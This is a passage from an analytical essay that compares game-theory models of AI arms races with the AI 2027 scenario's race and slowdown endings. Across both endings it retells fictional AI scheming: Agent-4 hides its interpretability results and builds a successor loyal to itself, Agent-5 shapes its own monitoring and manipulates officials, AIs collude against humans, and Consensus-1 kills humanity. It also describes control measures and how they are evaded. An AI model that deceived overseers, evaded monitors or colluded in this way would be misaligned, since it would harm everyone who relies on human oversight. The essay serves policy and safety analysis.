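In that model, the team with the best score always wins, however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a better score only improves the odds of winning. How much it improves them depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. With a score advantage of 0.35, a country wins about 59% of the time if *m* is 1 and about 97% of the time if *m* is 10. The earlier model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

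Luck generally makes the race safer because cutting corners brings less reward. It also changes the conclusion about information. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with two countries and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when *m* is below that.

They illustrate the benefits of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. They use the space race to illustrate the opposite effect. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind the Soviets and made them speed up. But the researchers fitted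 these cases to the theory afterwards, and other causes could explain both, so the cases are weak evidence for the theory.

The race in AI 2027 is highly decisive because two months are equivalent to years of ordinary progress, and the committee knows how close DeepCent is. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the most dangerous combination is high decisiveness, high enmity and a small, known gap. The situation might be different if the committee doubted that a slightly better AI would win, as some critics of the scenario do.

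### A rival that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a bigger lead can be more dangerous, whereas Armstrong and colleagues imply that it is always safer when everyone can see it. In the draft's model, two countries learn about a risky technology over time. In each period they can wait, deploy a weaker version they understand well, or deploy the strongest version they can build. For both countries, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

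A country that is far behind, or that doesn't much mind losing, usually waits. The danger comes from a country that is behind but still capable and badly wants to win. It deploys a technology it barely understands because it has little other chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who takes a shortcut because he can't win otherwise but isn't far enough behind to give up. The leading country may then hurry too, partly to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the trailing country catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, so the overall risk falls.

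DeepCent resembles this runner. It has a stolen model and much less compute than its American rivals combined, and its government fears losing. If a wider American lead made DeepCent more reckless, the lead would lower *q* but raise *r*, the chance that a victorious Chinese AI takes over. The committee would care about the rise in *r* to the extent that it prefers a safe Chinese victory to a takeover. It would also have less reason to slow down, because slowing down would risk worse outcomes. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), considers a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees to leave the dangerous technology alone.

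Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both countries deploy their strongest versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader also holds back until the laggard catches up. A discovery that lowers the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both countries might then take a risk they had been avoiding. Safety research is less likely to backfire at higher enmity, since the countries may already be taking the risk.

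This could be relevant to the CEO's compromise in AI 2027. If extra training and monitoring made Agent-4 only slightly safer, but the committee kept using it because of them, everyone could end up worse off than if the committee had shut it down.

### Pausing alone or together

In other models, governments face a simpler choice between racing and pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A safe victory is still worth 1, but a catastrophe is worth −*C*, which can be much worse than losing.

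If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels Roussel and colleagues consider, their formulas imply that a country evenly matched with its rival would pause alone only if *C* were at least about 5.9. If the rival paused too, the threshold would be 0.8. For a country that would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, the threshold for pausing alone is about 0.4. A large lead can therefore make a country willing to pause without an agreement it would otherwise need.

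Roussel and colleagues use the name "Subversion" for the case in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The slowdown ending begins similarly, with OpenBrain stopping to rebuild while DeepCent continues. However, the model assumes that a pause removes all the risk if the country that paused still wins, which favors pausing. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

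*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, is less encouraging about pausing alone. In its model, two equally matched countries choose between ordinary and accelerated development. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability *x* of being first. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and accelerated development by either country costs both of them *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *A* at 1, *B* at 0.3 and *x* at 0.1, that threshold is 0.28. If *c* is higher, the game becomes a version of the stag hunt, in which holding back together is stable.

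But in this model a country never gains by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's haste exposes both to the full danger, so the cautious country gives up its chance of winning and is no safer. In the committee's calculation, caution helps whenever the cautious country still wins, because only the winner's AI matters. The case for a unilateral slowdown depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth. If a recklessly built Chinese AI could take over even after America had built a safe one, a slowdown would need China's cooperation or some way of containing the Chinese AI.

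### Stopping and starting again

In most of the models so far, the players choose only once. A real leader could slow down for a few months, see what its rival does and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can do this, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while safety research can handle the best AI. Beyond that point, a disaster becomes more likely the further the AI gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a rate *β*.

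Whether the firms restrain themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as a single rate of disaster, the "effective hazard". If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a lasting joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down is an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what the rival does is not. Between these limits, either racing or slowing down is possible. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

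In one example the hazard is 0.9, between those limits, and the leader is slightly ahead. If the leader expects its rival to catch up and then slow down too, it does best to slow down. If the rival will race regardless, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. So a leader can have good reason to give up its lead, but only if it expects the rival to slow down afterwards.

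A leader that has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle may never stop, because safety would take a long time to catch up and the AI it already has would stay dangerous throughout the pause. This is an argument for slowing down early. By October 2027, OpenBrain is in a difficult position by this standard, but unlike the firms in the model, it can shut Agent-4 down and go back to a weaker AI.

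Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its internal models for a time *L*, it can cheat and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that ignorance is safest, but its teams choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. When players can respond, information lets them make their restraint conditional on their rival's. The value of knowing a rival's progress therefore depends on whether each side can act on it in time.

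### Which assumptions AI 2027 shares

AI 2027 shares the main assumptions of *Racing to the Precipice*: the first superintelligence decides the future, precautions slow development, a takeover is a disaster for everyone, and the two leading projects know they are close together. In that model, enemies who know the lead is small take almost no precautions. The race ending is therefore close to what the model would predict, but the slowdown ending needs further explanation.

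One possible explanation is that capability changes during the story. China raises its capability by stealing Agent-2, and in the slowdown ending OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' compute. In the model, OpenBrain can then choose a higher *s* without lowering its score *c* − *s*.

Safety is also harder to separate from capability in the story than in the models. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* gives up a fixed amount of performance for each unit of safety. OpenBrain would give up the AI that does its research, so for each week without Agent-4 it would lose up to a year of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. But its AIs also do alignment research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a constant speed, whereas OpenBrain might speed it up if it had an AI it could trust with the work.

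The models mostly assume that the players know how much danger they are accepting. OpenBrain's leaders disagree with their safety team about how great that danger is, and they have personal reasons to keep going. A developer that overestimates its safety takes more risk than it intends, which could make a race more dangerous than the models predict, even if enmity is low.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner takes everything, but in the slowdown ending China's misaligned AI survives long enough to make a deal with the American one. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. Both countries then become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and depends partly on a rival that may take no precautions. By that reasoning, a more realistic race in which the losing AI still affects the outcome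 would give America less reason to slow down alone and more reason to want China to slow down too.

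## The race ending and why nobody stops

After the vote to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain announces new safety measures. In practice, it edits the Spec, retrains the model a little with a new technique, and is satisfied when the warning signs go away. The safety team had already shown, using deliberately misaligned models, that this is a poor test. *AI 2027* says, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work."

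The fixes are attractive because they require almost no sacrifice. The company keeps its best researcher, the officials keep their lead over DeepCent, and both can say they responded to the memo.

Agent-4's main task is now to design Agent-5, which it builds around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. About ten human alignment researchers could notice, but they face 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Copies of Agent-3 help them, but Agent-3 can't reliably tell a good solution from one that only looks good. The weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's explanations as suspicious, and the safety team writes more memos, which the company ignores like the earlier ones.

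### The offer in November

Agent-5 is ready in November 2027. It has 400,000 copies, and each is twice as far above the best human genius at AI research as that genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist. If the Oversight Committee gives it more freedom, Agent-5 can offer profitable products, smoother dealings with the government and, by working with the military, a decisive victory over China. The committee is delighted and agrees.

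DeepCent has slipped from two months behind to three. China's General Secretary, who fears both regime change and misalignment, offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and the race continues.

A three-month lead could allow a longer pause than a two-month lead, and with a treaty OpenBrain might be able to pause without losing any of its lead. But OpenBrain's leaders think they have already dealt with the danger, so they see little reason to spend time on safety, and the extra month also brings them closer to winning.

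Kokotajlo expects real companies to behave similarly. He used to support a plan in which a responsible developer would get ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had become disillusioned, and that he expected a company to carry on without seriously changing its focus even if it had a lead of three to six months. He said many employees think today's models are fairly well behaved and that they can fix the remaining problems as they go. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he said most people at the companies were "basically aiming for the race ending", since they expect to beat China and solve alignment along the way. This is one former OpenAI employee's impression, but it would explain why a company with a lead might not use it for safety.

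The expected-value formula from the last section can also show why the weaker side asks for a treaty and the stronger side refuses, even if they agree about the danger. Suppose America has a 95% chance of winning the race. As before, each country values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 0.3 and an AI takeover at 0. A treaty that removed the risk of takeover and left the two countries equal might be worth 0.65 to each, halfway between winning and losing. These numbers are again invented.

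| Country | Value of racing with no takeover risk | With a 5% risk | With a 40% risk | Value of an equal treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| America | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.579 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.335 | 0.318 | 0.201 | 0.65 |

China prefers the treaty even if the AIs are perfectly safe. America prefers it only if the risk of takeover is above about 33%. If the two countries were evenly matched, any risk at all would make both prefer it. As its lead grows, the leader therefore becomes less interested in a treaty, even though it can more easily pause.

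The refusal doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would sign an enforceable treaty. America's leaders behave as if they were playing Deadlock, the game described earlier. They are also wrong about their own payoffs, because in the story Agent-5 is certain to betray them. Racing is therefore worth close to nothing to America, and even an equal treaty would be far better.

China is also offering concessions, though *AI 2027* doesn't say what they are. Suppose that whatever America gains from them, China loses. With a 5% risk of takeover, America would need a treaty worth more than 0.917. That would leave China with up to 0.383, still more than the 0.318 it expects from racing. Even a very lopsided treaty could therefore make both countries better off, because it would remove the risk of takeover, which threatens both. Such a bargain is possible unless that risk is zero.

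So even leaders who are confident of winning need another reason to refuse. They may think the risk is negligible, doubt that China would keep its word, or care more about their own power than about the country's prospects. The story mentions only that they are winning. This is a little surprising given the war games behind it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that probably most of them had strong demand for a deal, including from the players leading America and China. The main obstacle was each side's fear that the other would hide a data center and keep going. Negotiations that failed over verification would have been closer to what usually happened in those games than a flat refusal, although the AI researchers and policy staff who played them may worry more about misalignment than a real President would.

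*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the question of what to do after winning. Agent-5's promise of a military victory gives OpenBrain's leaders an answer, since a defeated China couldn't catch up, but it also gives China a strong reason to fear losing.

### How AI advice closes off a later stop

In October, the committee could reasonably have decided to continue unless the evidence got worse. But by November, much of its evidence comes from Agent-5, the AI it would have to stop. Agent-5 has designed a large part of the system that monitors it. Older models are supposed to watch it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, which makes it hard to justify paying for either as a monitor, so Agent-2 does most of the monitoring.

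Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that none appears. It also knows what would make the committee more trusting, and produces plenty of it. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing seems to have gone wrong since.

The lack of trouble is much weaker evidence that Agent-5 is aligned than it seems. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that Agent-5 is misaligned. Suppose also that an aligned AI has a 99% chance of getting through the next few months without an alarming incident, and that a misaligned AI waiting for more power has a 95% chance. If those months pass calmly, the official's estimate that Agent-5 is misaligned should fall only from 30% to about 29%. In the story, however, people become more confident with each quiet week.

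In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 persuades people through ordinary office politics and lobbying. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note on persuasion that they aren't sure even a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and they think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. It has the advantage of arguing for something powerful people already believe and want, and it gives them very good advice on other subjects.

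By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5, and most of them do so for hours every day and benefit greatly from it. *AI 2027* compares losing access to both working without a laptop and being abandoned by your best friend. Some refuse to use Agent-5 and lose out to rivals who do. An official who became suspicious would therefore have to give up an advantage that competitors kept, much as a country does when it slows down alone. Officials have more and more to lose by stopping, while the evidence for stopping is disappearing.

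In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup by then, but people could still shut it down, so it prefers to gain influence gradually. MIRI's essay likewise describes the game as "basically over" once Agent-5 can influence the people in charge of it. The October decision is formally temporary, but the committee has only about two months to reverse it.

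In 2028 the public also gains a reason to want AI development to continue. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 for general use, and incomes and tax revenues rise very quickly. Many people lose their jobs, but governments that follow Agent-5's advice treat them generously enough that they don't mind. People make fun of the AI safety community for predicting disasters that haven't happened. Its remaining members point out that superintelligent AIs wrote the arguments for their own safety, but others dismiss this as a desperate argument.

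### Robots and weapons

The leaders have mostly been attracted by the prospect of victory and the AIs' useful advice, but in 2028 fear becomes more important. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using its AIs to build terrifying weapons, including hypersonic missiles and systems that could help with a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist anything China produces within a few months. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

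One American idea is a fleet of undersea drones that would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. Submarines are hard to destroy, so they normally allow a country to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that expected to lose this protection soon would have good reason to build new weapons quickly, even if it had no wish to attack. Its rival would see the new weapons and have the same reason to build more.

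American commanders are uncomfortable removing humans from decisions about the use of force, but they accept it because they fear falling behind. This part of the story does resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be safer if both kept people in control, but each is afraid to do so alone. The fears are also self-fulfilling. Both countries have enormous arsenals by 2029, whether or not the first warnings about Chinese weapons were accurate.

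To build them, America and China set up special economic zones where AIs plan production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Agent-5 directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most make more factories and robots. By the end of 2028, the factories produce a million robots a month. If the zones were cut off from the rest of the economy, they would double in size in about a year, compared with roughly 20 years for the modern world economy. Trade with the human economy makes them grow even faster.

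Kokotajlo and colleagues based this speed on mobilization in the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and output rose enormously. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group guessed superintelligent managers could transform an economy about five times as fast. He argued that the best human industrialists already work several times faster than their competitors, which suggests that people are not close to the limit. He expects regulation and other practical obstacles to slow the process "enormously", which he says is why it takes a whole year in the story. If the guess of five is too high, people would have longer to change course.

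He also argues that countries would want to build this fast because a country without a robot industry would lose wars to one that had it, and because investors who had already made a fortune from superintelligence would be eager to pay for robots. Profit could therefore keep the build-up going even without competition from China.

Kokotajlo thinks leaders will come to see the race as a matter of survival partly because their AIs will tell them so, correctly. This is plausible if the other side really is racing, but an adviser that could see that danger could presumably also see the case for an agreement, which Kokotajlo hopes leaders will choose. In the race ending, the AI advisers give biased advice because they benefit from the build-up, which gives them factories, weapons and eventually the means to survive without people. China's AI has also recognized what Agent-5 is doing, and the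 two have agreed to support each other against humans, while the governments still think they are competing with each other.

### Extinction

The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty that replaces both countries' AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves its predecessors' goals. For a while, most diseases have cures, there is no poverty, and people live comfortably on a government income. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower humanity. Each week without an attack makes people more confident that none will come, but Consensus-1 is waiting because the delay makes it stronger.

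By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 asks to expand into areas where people live. Trillions of dollars are at stake and it already controls governments and the media, so it gets permission easily. About three months later it decides people are in the way. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors.

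Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions this last step in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that in the story, medicine can cure cancer and even aging by 2029, yet people's defenses against a biological attack barely improve. He thinks a fair analysis should give the defenders "AI superpowers" too, which would make the attack far from certain to succeed.

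This is a strong objection if people have powerful AIs that they can trust. In the race ending they don't, because the same AI would be running their laboratories and their armies. Better defenses would have to be in place, outside that AI's control, well before 2030. MIRI's essay doubts the ending for the opposite reason, arguing that a superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't need a special weapon to get rid of people, and might keep some of them in a thoroughly domesticated form. The argument for stopping in October 2027 depends on people losing control and doesn't require this particular method of killing them.

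The race ending depends on the AI being misaligned, and Kokotajlo and Alexander disagree about how likely that is. In the interview with Patel, Kokotajlo put the overall chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 70% and Alexander at about 20%. Alexander thought ordinary training might produce something like alignment. If it did, the same decision to race could end in an American victory, though a very small group of people might then control the AI.

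### Would leaders ignore the warnings?

An obvious objection to this branch is that people who had seen the case against Agent-4 wouldn't put its successor in charge of the army. An AI takeover would hurt them as much as anyone, so they would have good reason to be careful.

Patel made the related objection that even clever liars get caught, because it's hard to keep a false story consistent. With so many copies of an AI working across the economy, one of them would eventually slip up. Kokotajlo replied that this happens before the October vote, and that he would expect more slips later. But the first evidence isn't conclusive and the pressure to race is strong, so the leaders settle for a shallow fix. By the time another slip occurs, the AI is much more powerful, the economy depends on it, and people are frightened by news of Chinese killer drones.

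Alexander added that people get used to bad behavior once they can explain it. He said that ten years earlier, many would have called an AI lying to its users a clear sign of misalignment, but AIs now lie all the time and people, including him, regard it as a side effect of training. He expects companies to train away each new failure until the AI stops making mistakes that anyone worries about. In its essay, MIRI similarly expects many ambiguous alarms, which teach the people in power to ignore them.

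Discounting such warnings can be reasonable. Patel noted that some problems researchers once considered very hard, such as getting an AI to understand what people mean by an instruction, had largely gone away as models improved. A leader who remembered this might expect the next problem to go away too. Relying on that expectation in October is a mistake because being wrong would be so harmful and a chance to check is about to disappear.

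Still, these reasons show that leaders could ignore the evidence, not that they would. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story from the same group, AI Futures Project, describes leaders who act on it. In this story, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. A few months before the memo leaks, a rival's AI causes the deaths of four hospital patients by removing a safety check from their medication software. After the leak, the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor's AI to test each other. The results are again ambiguous, but the official report finds Agent-4 "more likely than not to be misaligned" and warns that further training probably wouldn't fix it. The White House orders OpenBrain to shut it down despite the danger of losing to China, reasoning that if the AI is misaligned, neither country will win.

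The group assumed a somewhat more competent government for this version, so the story isn't independent evidence that a real government would stop. But it suggests that a recent disaster and a second developer able to test the AI could make a difference. In the same story, China's experts read the published test results with help from their own AI, which is secretly allied with Agent-4. Their AI encourages them to doubt the findings, and most come to think that Agent-4 is, if anything, the better aligned of the two American models.

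## The slowdown ending and what pays for the pause

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running for a while, because the people who want to race still have a lot of influence. But the company locks the shared memory that half a million copies had been using to exchange thoughts directly. The copies now have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker AIs can read every message.

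Agent-4's copies can no longer agree on a story, so they have to invent new lies to protect the earlier ones, and the safety team uses these lies to train a lie detector. AI companies already had lie detectors but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers. It previously had about ten people with at least a year's experience of aligning superhuman AI, so its expertise grows fivefold, and the newcomers are less likely to assume that its methods work.

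The decisive evidence against Agent-4 comes from an interrogation. Agent-4 had been working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's thoughts from its internal workings. The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about this work. The versions all give the same simple excuse, that the techniques are too complicated for humans. But the researchers are experts in the field, and when they press for details, the versions contradict one another. Agent-4 had in fact mostly solved the problem and was hiding its results so that it could use them to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts it down. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that most people would have needed far less evidence than OpenBrain's leaders did.

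All of this happens in October. The committee votes without knowing whether Agent-4 is scheming, and an investigation settles the question within a few weeks. In the race ending, OpenBrain could have investigated in the same way before deciding whether to rebuild. Cutting Agent-4's copies off from one another would have slowed OpenBrain's research, but probably by much less than replacing Agent-4 does in the slowdown ending.

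### What the pause costs

With Agent-4 gone, OpenBrain restarts older models such as Agent-3, and its enlarged safety team explores dozens of approaches. Most of the resources go to "faithful chain of thought", in which the AI has to reason in written English, as the AIs of 2025 did. The developers avoid rewarding thoughts for looking nice, since that could teach the AI to disguise them.

The resulting model, Safer-1, builds on the early training of Agent-2, the model China stole, and does not use the neuralese that made later models' thoughts unreadable. Software rewords its thoughts to disrupt any coded messages, and on large tasks separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training mostly rewards the same behavior as before. But people can follow its reasoning, so they would soon notice any serious plotting. They can also read its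 thoughts to learn how its goals differ from those in the Spec.

OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because AI research now moves so fast that people have little chance of keeping up on their own. Agent-4 has a record of sabotaging this kind of work, but OpenBrain trusts that it can keep Agent-4 under control.

OpenBrain gives up speed for an AI whose thoughts it can read. By October, Agent-4 could make algorithms improve 70 times as fast as human researchers alone, while Safer-1 manages only 20 times. Each week that OpenBrain uses Safer-1 instead of Agent-4, it loses 50 weeks of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. By the rough formula from the start of the story, which also counts the steady growth in compute, overall AI progress drops from about 35 times its normal speed to about 10 times, which is still extremely fast.

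OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and 25 in August, so a multiplier of 20 puts its research back to roughly where it was in midsummer. DeepCent, which was two months behind in October, is at about the same point. By December the two companies have AIs of similar ability, and OpenBrain has "burned their lead", in the words of a footnote. OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, appears in January and roughly matches October's Agent-4. The slowdown has therefore taken about three months, which is longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead.

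| Date | OpenBrain's main AI | Progress multiplier | OpenBrain's compute compared with DeepCent's | OpenBrain's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early October 2027 | Agent-4 | 70 | 2 times | Two months ahead |
| November 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 | 5 times | Lead shrinking |
| December 2027 | Safer-1 | Above 20 | 5 times | Level |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | About 70 | 5 times | Close to level |
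| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 (DeepCent: 150) | 5 times | Slightly ahead |

### Compute from five rivals

The jump in the fourth column comes from a deal in November. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and have them sell most of their compute to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent still has about 10%.

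The companies don't sue, even though their leaders want to keep their power and think less of OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. They also accept token payments for computers they could have sold for enormous sums. In return, the leaders and much of their staff join the merged project and get a share in running it. This could be a good deal for companies that were losing the race anyway, because they give up a small chance of winning alone for a place in the project most likely to win.

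AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projects that by December 2027 the world will have AI compute equal to 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, ten times as much as in March 2025. Moving 30% of that to OpenBrain would give it the equivalent of 30 million more H100s, three times DeepCent's supply and three times what the whole world had in March 2025. American companies and agencies keep another 20% of the world total outside the project because it is scattered among small clusters, needed for critical services or too hard to secure.

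In the past, gifted researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with its V3 model. But by late 2027 in the scenario, AIs do all the AI research in both countries. If those AIs are about equally good, the side with more chips can run more copies and more experiments. OpenBrain's compute advantage therefore continues to help it after two months of safety work have used up a two-month lead.

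The White House had planned to centralize American chips in August and could have done so while continuing to use Agent-4, so this compute was available without the slowdown. Losing the lead to DeepCent gives everyone a reason to use it.

Real companies probably wouldn't agree so easily. Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's essay, expects American developers to distrust each other and stay in a tight race unless the government nationalizes them, and he thinks employees' loyalty to their own companies would be a major obstacle. He also thinks the story exaggerates the leader's advantage over other American companies. Kokotajlo partly agreed in a reply to the essay. He said he now saw the race as closer than *AI 2027* assumed, but still thought it reasonable to guess that in a few years one company would be a couple of months ahead. A company only weeks behind OpenBrain would have much less reason to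 accept a token payment, since it might win by itself.

The merger also gives one small group control of nearly all of America's frontier AI. The Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members are tempted to take power for themselves, so the committee adopts rules to restrain them. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, and its formal orders to the AIs override those of individual leaders. Every member can read the logs of all other members' conversations with the AIs. Others can also read Safer-1's thoughts, so an executive can't easily make it secretly loyal to himself. These rules protect members from one another but do little for people outside the committee.

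### China asks for a slowdown

Most of China's leverage in December comes from the threat of war. Both projects now have security designed to stop a hostile government, and neither can easily break into the other. American cyberattacks still slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to check its data repeatedly for sabotage. OpenBrain loses less time because it has more compute to spare and doesn't keep everything in one place. DeepCent loses about a week of progress per month, so the attacks help OpenBrain less than its extra compute does.

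Chinese leaders can see that the two AIs are about equal for now, but they expect America to use its compute to build an insurmountable lead. They want both countries to slow down and are considering war if America refuses. They were already preparing to invade Taiwan.

Diplomats discuss a complete pause in AI development, a single international research project and an international regulator like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The two governments could also go to war or do nothing. Both have already been working on ways to verify an agreement, but AI Futures Project describes the outcome as "Nothing." The main obstacle is political. Neither government wants to be seen giving in. Their engineers are fairly optimistic about verification, but neither government believes it could guarantee the other's honesty. Washington then tightens its export controls again and requires chips to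 carry tamper-resistant devices that can report their location.

In December, America has less to gain from an equal treaty than the current balance suggests, because it has five times as much compute as China and can expect to pull ahead. December otherwise looks like the best time for a deal, since the two countries have equally capable AIs, and in the example from the race ending, evenly matched countries both preferred an equal treaty at any risk of takeover. But the compute that makes up for the pause also weakens America's interest in slowing down together, and it gives China a reason to think about war before the gap grows. America could perhaps have offered to leave some of its new compute unused in return for Chinese restraint, though nobody in the story seems to suggest this.

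### A quick fix in Beijing

In January, OpenBrain achieves the goal of its slowdown with Safer-2, a model that is aligned as well as readable. Safer-1 and the hundreds of alignment researchers who joined the project over the previous month developed it by trial and error. They trained many models in different ways, read the models' thoughts to see how each one's goals differed from the Spec, and changed the training accordingly.

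From this point, the plan is for each AI to check the next. Safer-3 will be much smarter and have a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, so people won't be able to read its thoughts. Safer-2 will be able to read them, and people trust Safer-2 because they can still read its thoughts. Safer-3 will then help oversee Safer-4, and so on. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. People read the reports and argue about whether the next model is safe, because the plan requires them not to trust the AIs completely. According to AI Futures Project, hundreds of top researchers working without AI would need many years to do the same work.

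DeepCent suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned, but it can't pause as OpenBrain did because it has no lead to give up and no domestic competitors left whose chips it could take.

China therefore looks for an alignment method that is quick and barely affects performance. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one. The field is so young and unsettled that a government can find an expert to call almost any method safe, especially their own. DeepCent has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August, but everyone present thinks one of the methods will work, so Chinese leaders order the company to use it. They hope their tests, perhaps simple lie detectors and checks on behavior, will reveal the problem if the method fails.

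OpenBrain's leaders deceive themselves in much the same way in the race ending, where they have more room to do better. The Chinese leaders' choice is easier to understand. If they believe that pausing alone would mean certain defeat, they may prefer even a poor chance that the quick fix works.

### "We win, they lose"

By February, OpenBrain is moving ahead again. Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every intellectual task and gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 200, while DeepCent-1 gives DeepCent a multiplier of 150. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that these numbers are very uncertain. OpenBrain can also assign hundreds of thousands of AI agents to disrupt China's development zone, mostly from outside, through its chip suppliers, power supply and the few people who still work there. These attacks, and the precautions DeepCent must take against them, now slow China's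 progress by 40%.

In October, opponents of a slowdown had said that sabotaging DeepCent would probably require military strikes. But once OpenBrain's AI is good enough, the company can do part of the sabotage with software. The risk of war remains, however, because China knows it is losing ground.

OpenBrain's new lead grows slowly. With multipliers of 200 for OpenBrain and 150 for DeepCent, OpenBrain gains 50 months of algorithmic progress at the old human pace for each month of racing, which is about a week of work at its current speed. If the 40% slowdown comes on top of the difference in multipliers, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90 and OpenBrain gains a little over two weeks each month. At those rates, even with five times as much compute as DeepCent, OpenBrain would need roughly four to eight months to rebuild the two-month lead it used up during three months of caution in the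 autumn.

The President and OpenBrain's CEO now rely on Safer-3 for advice. Its 400,000 copies think at 75 times human speed and prepare full reports on questions they predict people will ask. When researchers ask for the most dangerous thing it could do, it gives them a plan for making "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. It also predicts that it could advance civilization by decades in a year or two if the country used it aggressively throughout the economy and the military.

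Safer-3 describes three strategies to the government. If America holds its AIs back while China lets its own improve themselves, China will gain an overwhelming advantage. If America races, it may eventually be able to defeat China by force or bring it down from within, but China may see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one. A deal could give each country most of what it wants and leave more time to manage the change. Safer-3 also warns that there may be unknown risks of losing control of its successors, and thinks it could reduce them if it had more freedom to be cautious.

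The President consults his advisers and the committee and chooses to race. The story calls his strategy "We win, they lose", a phrase from the technology investor Marc Andreessen. He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, the two countries can reach a deal before the war turns nuclear. DeepCent-1 gives China's leaders similar arguments. Both countries set up special economic zones for robot factories, as they do in the race ending.

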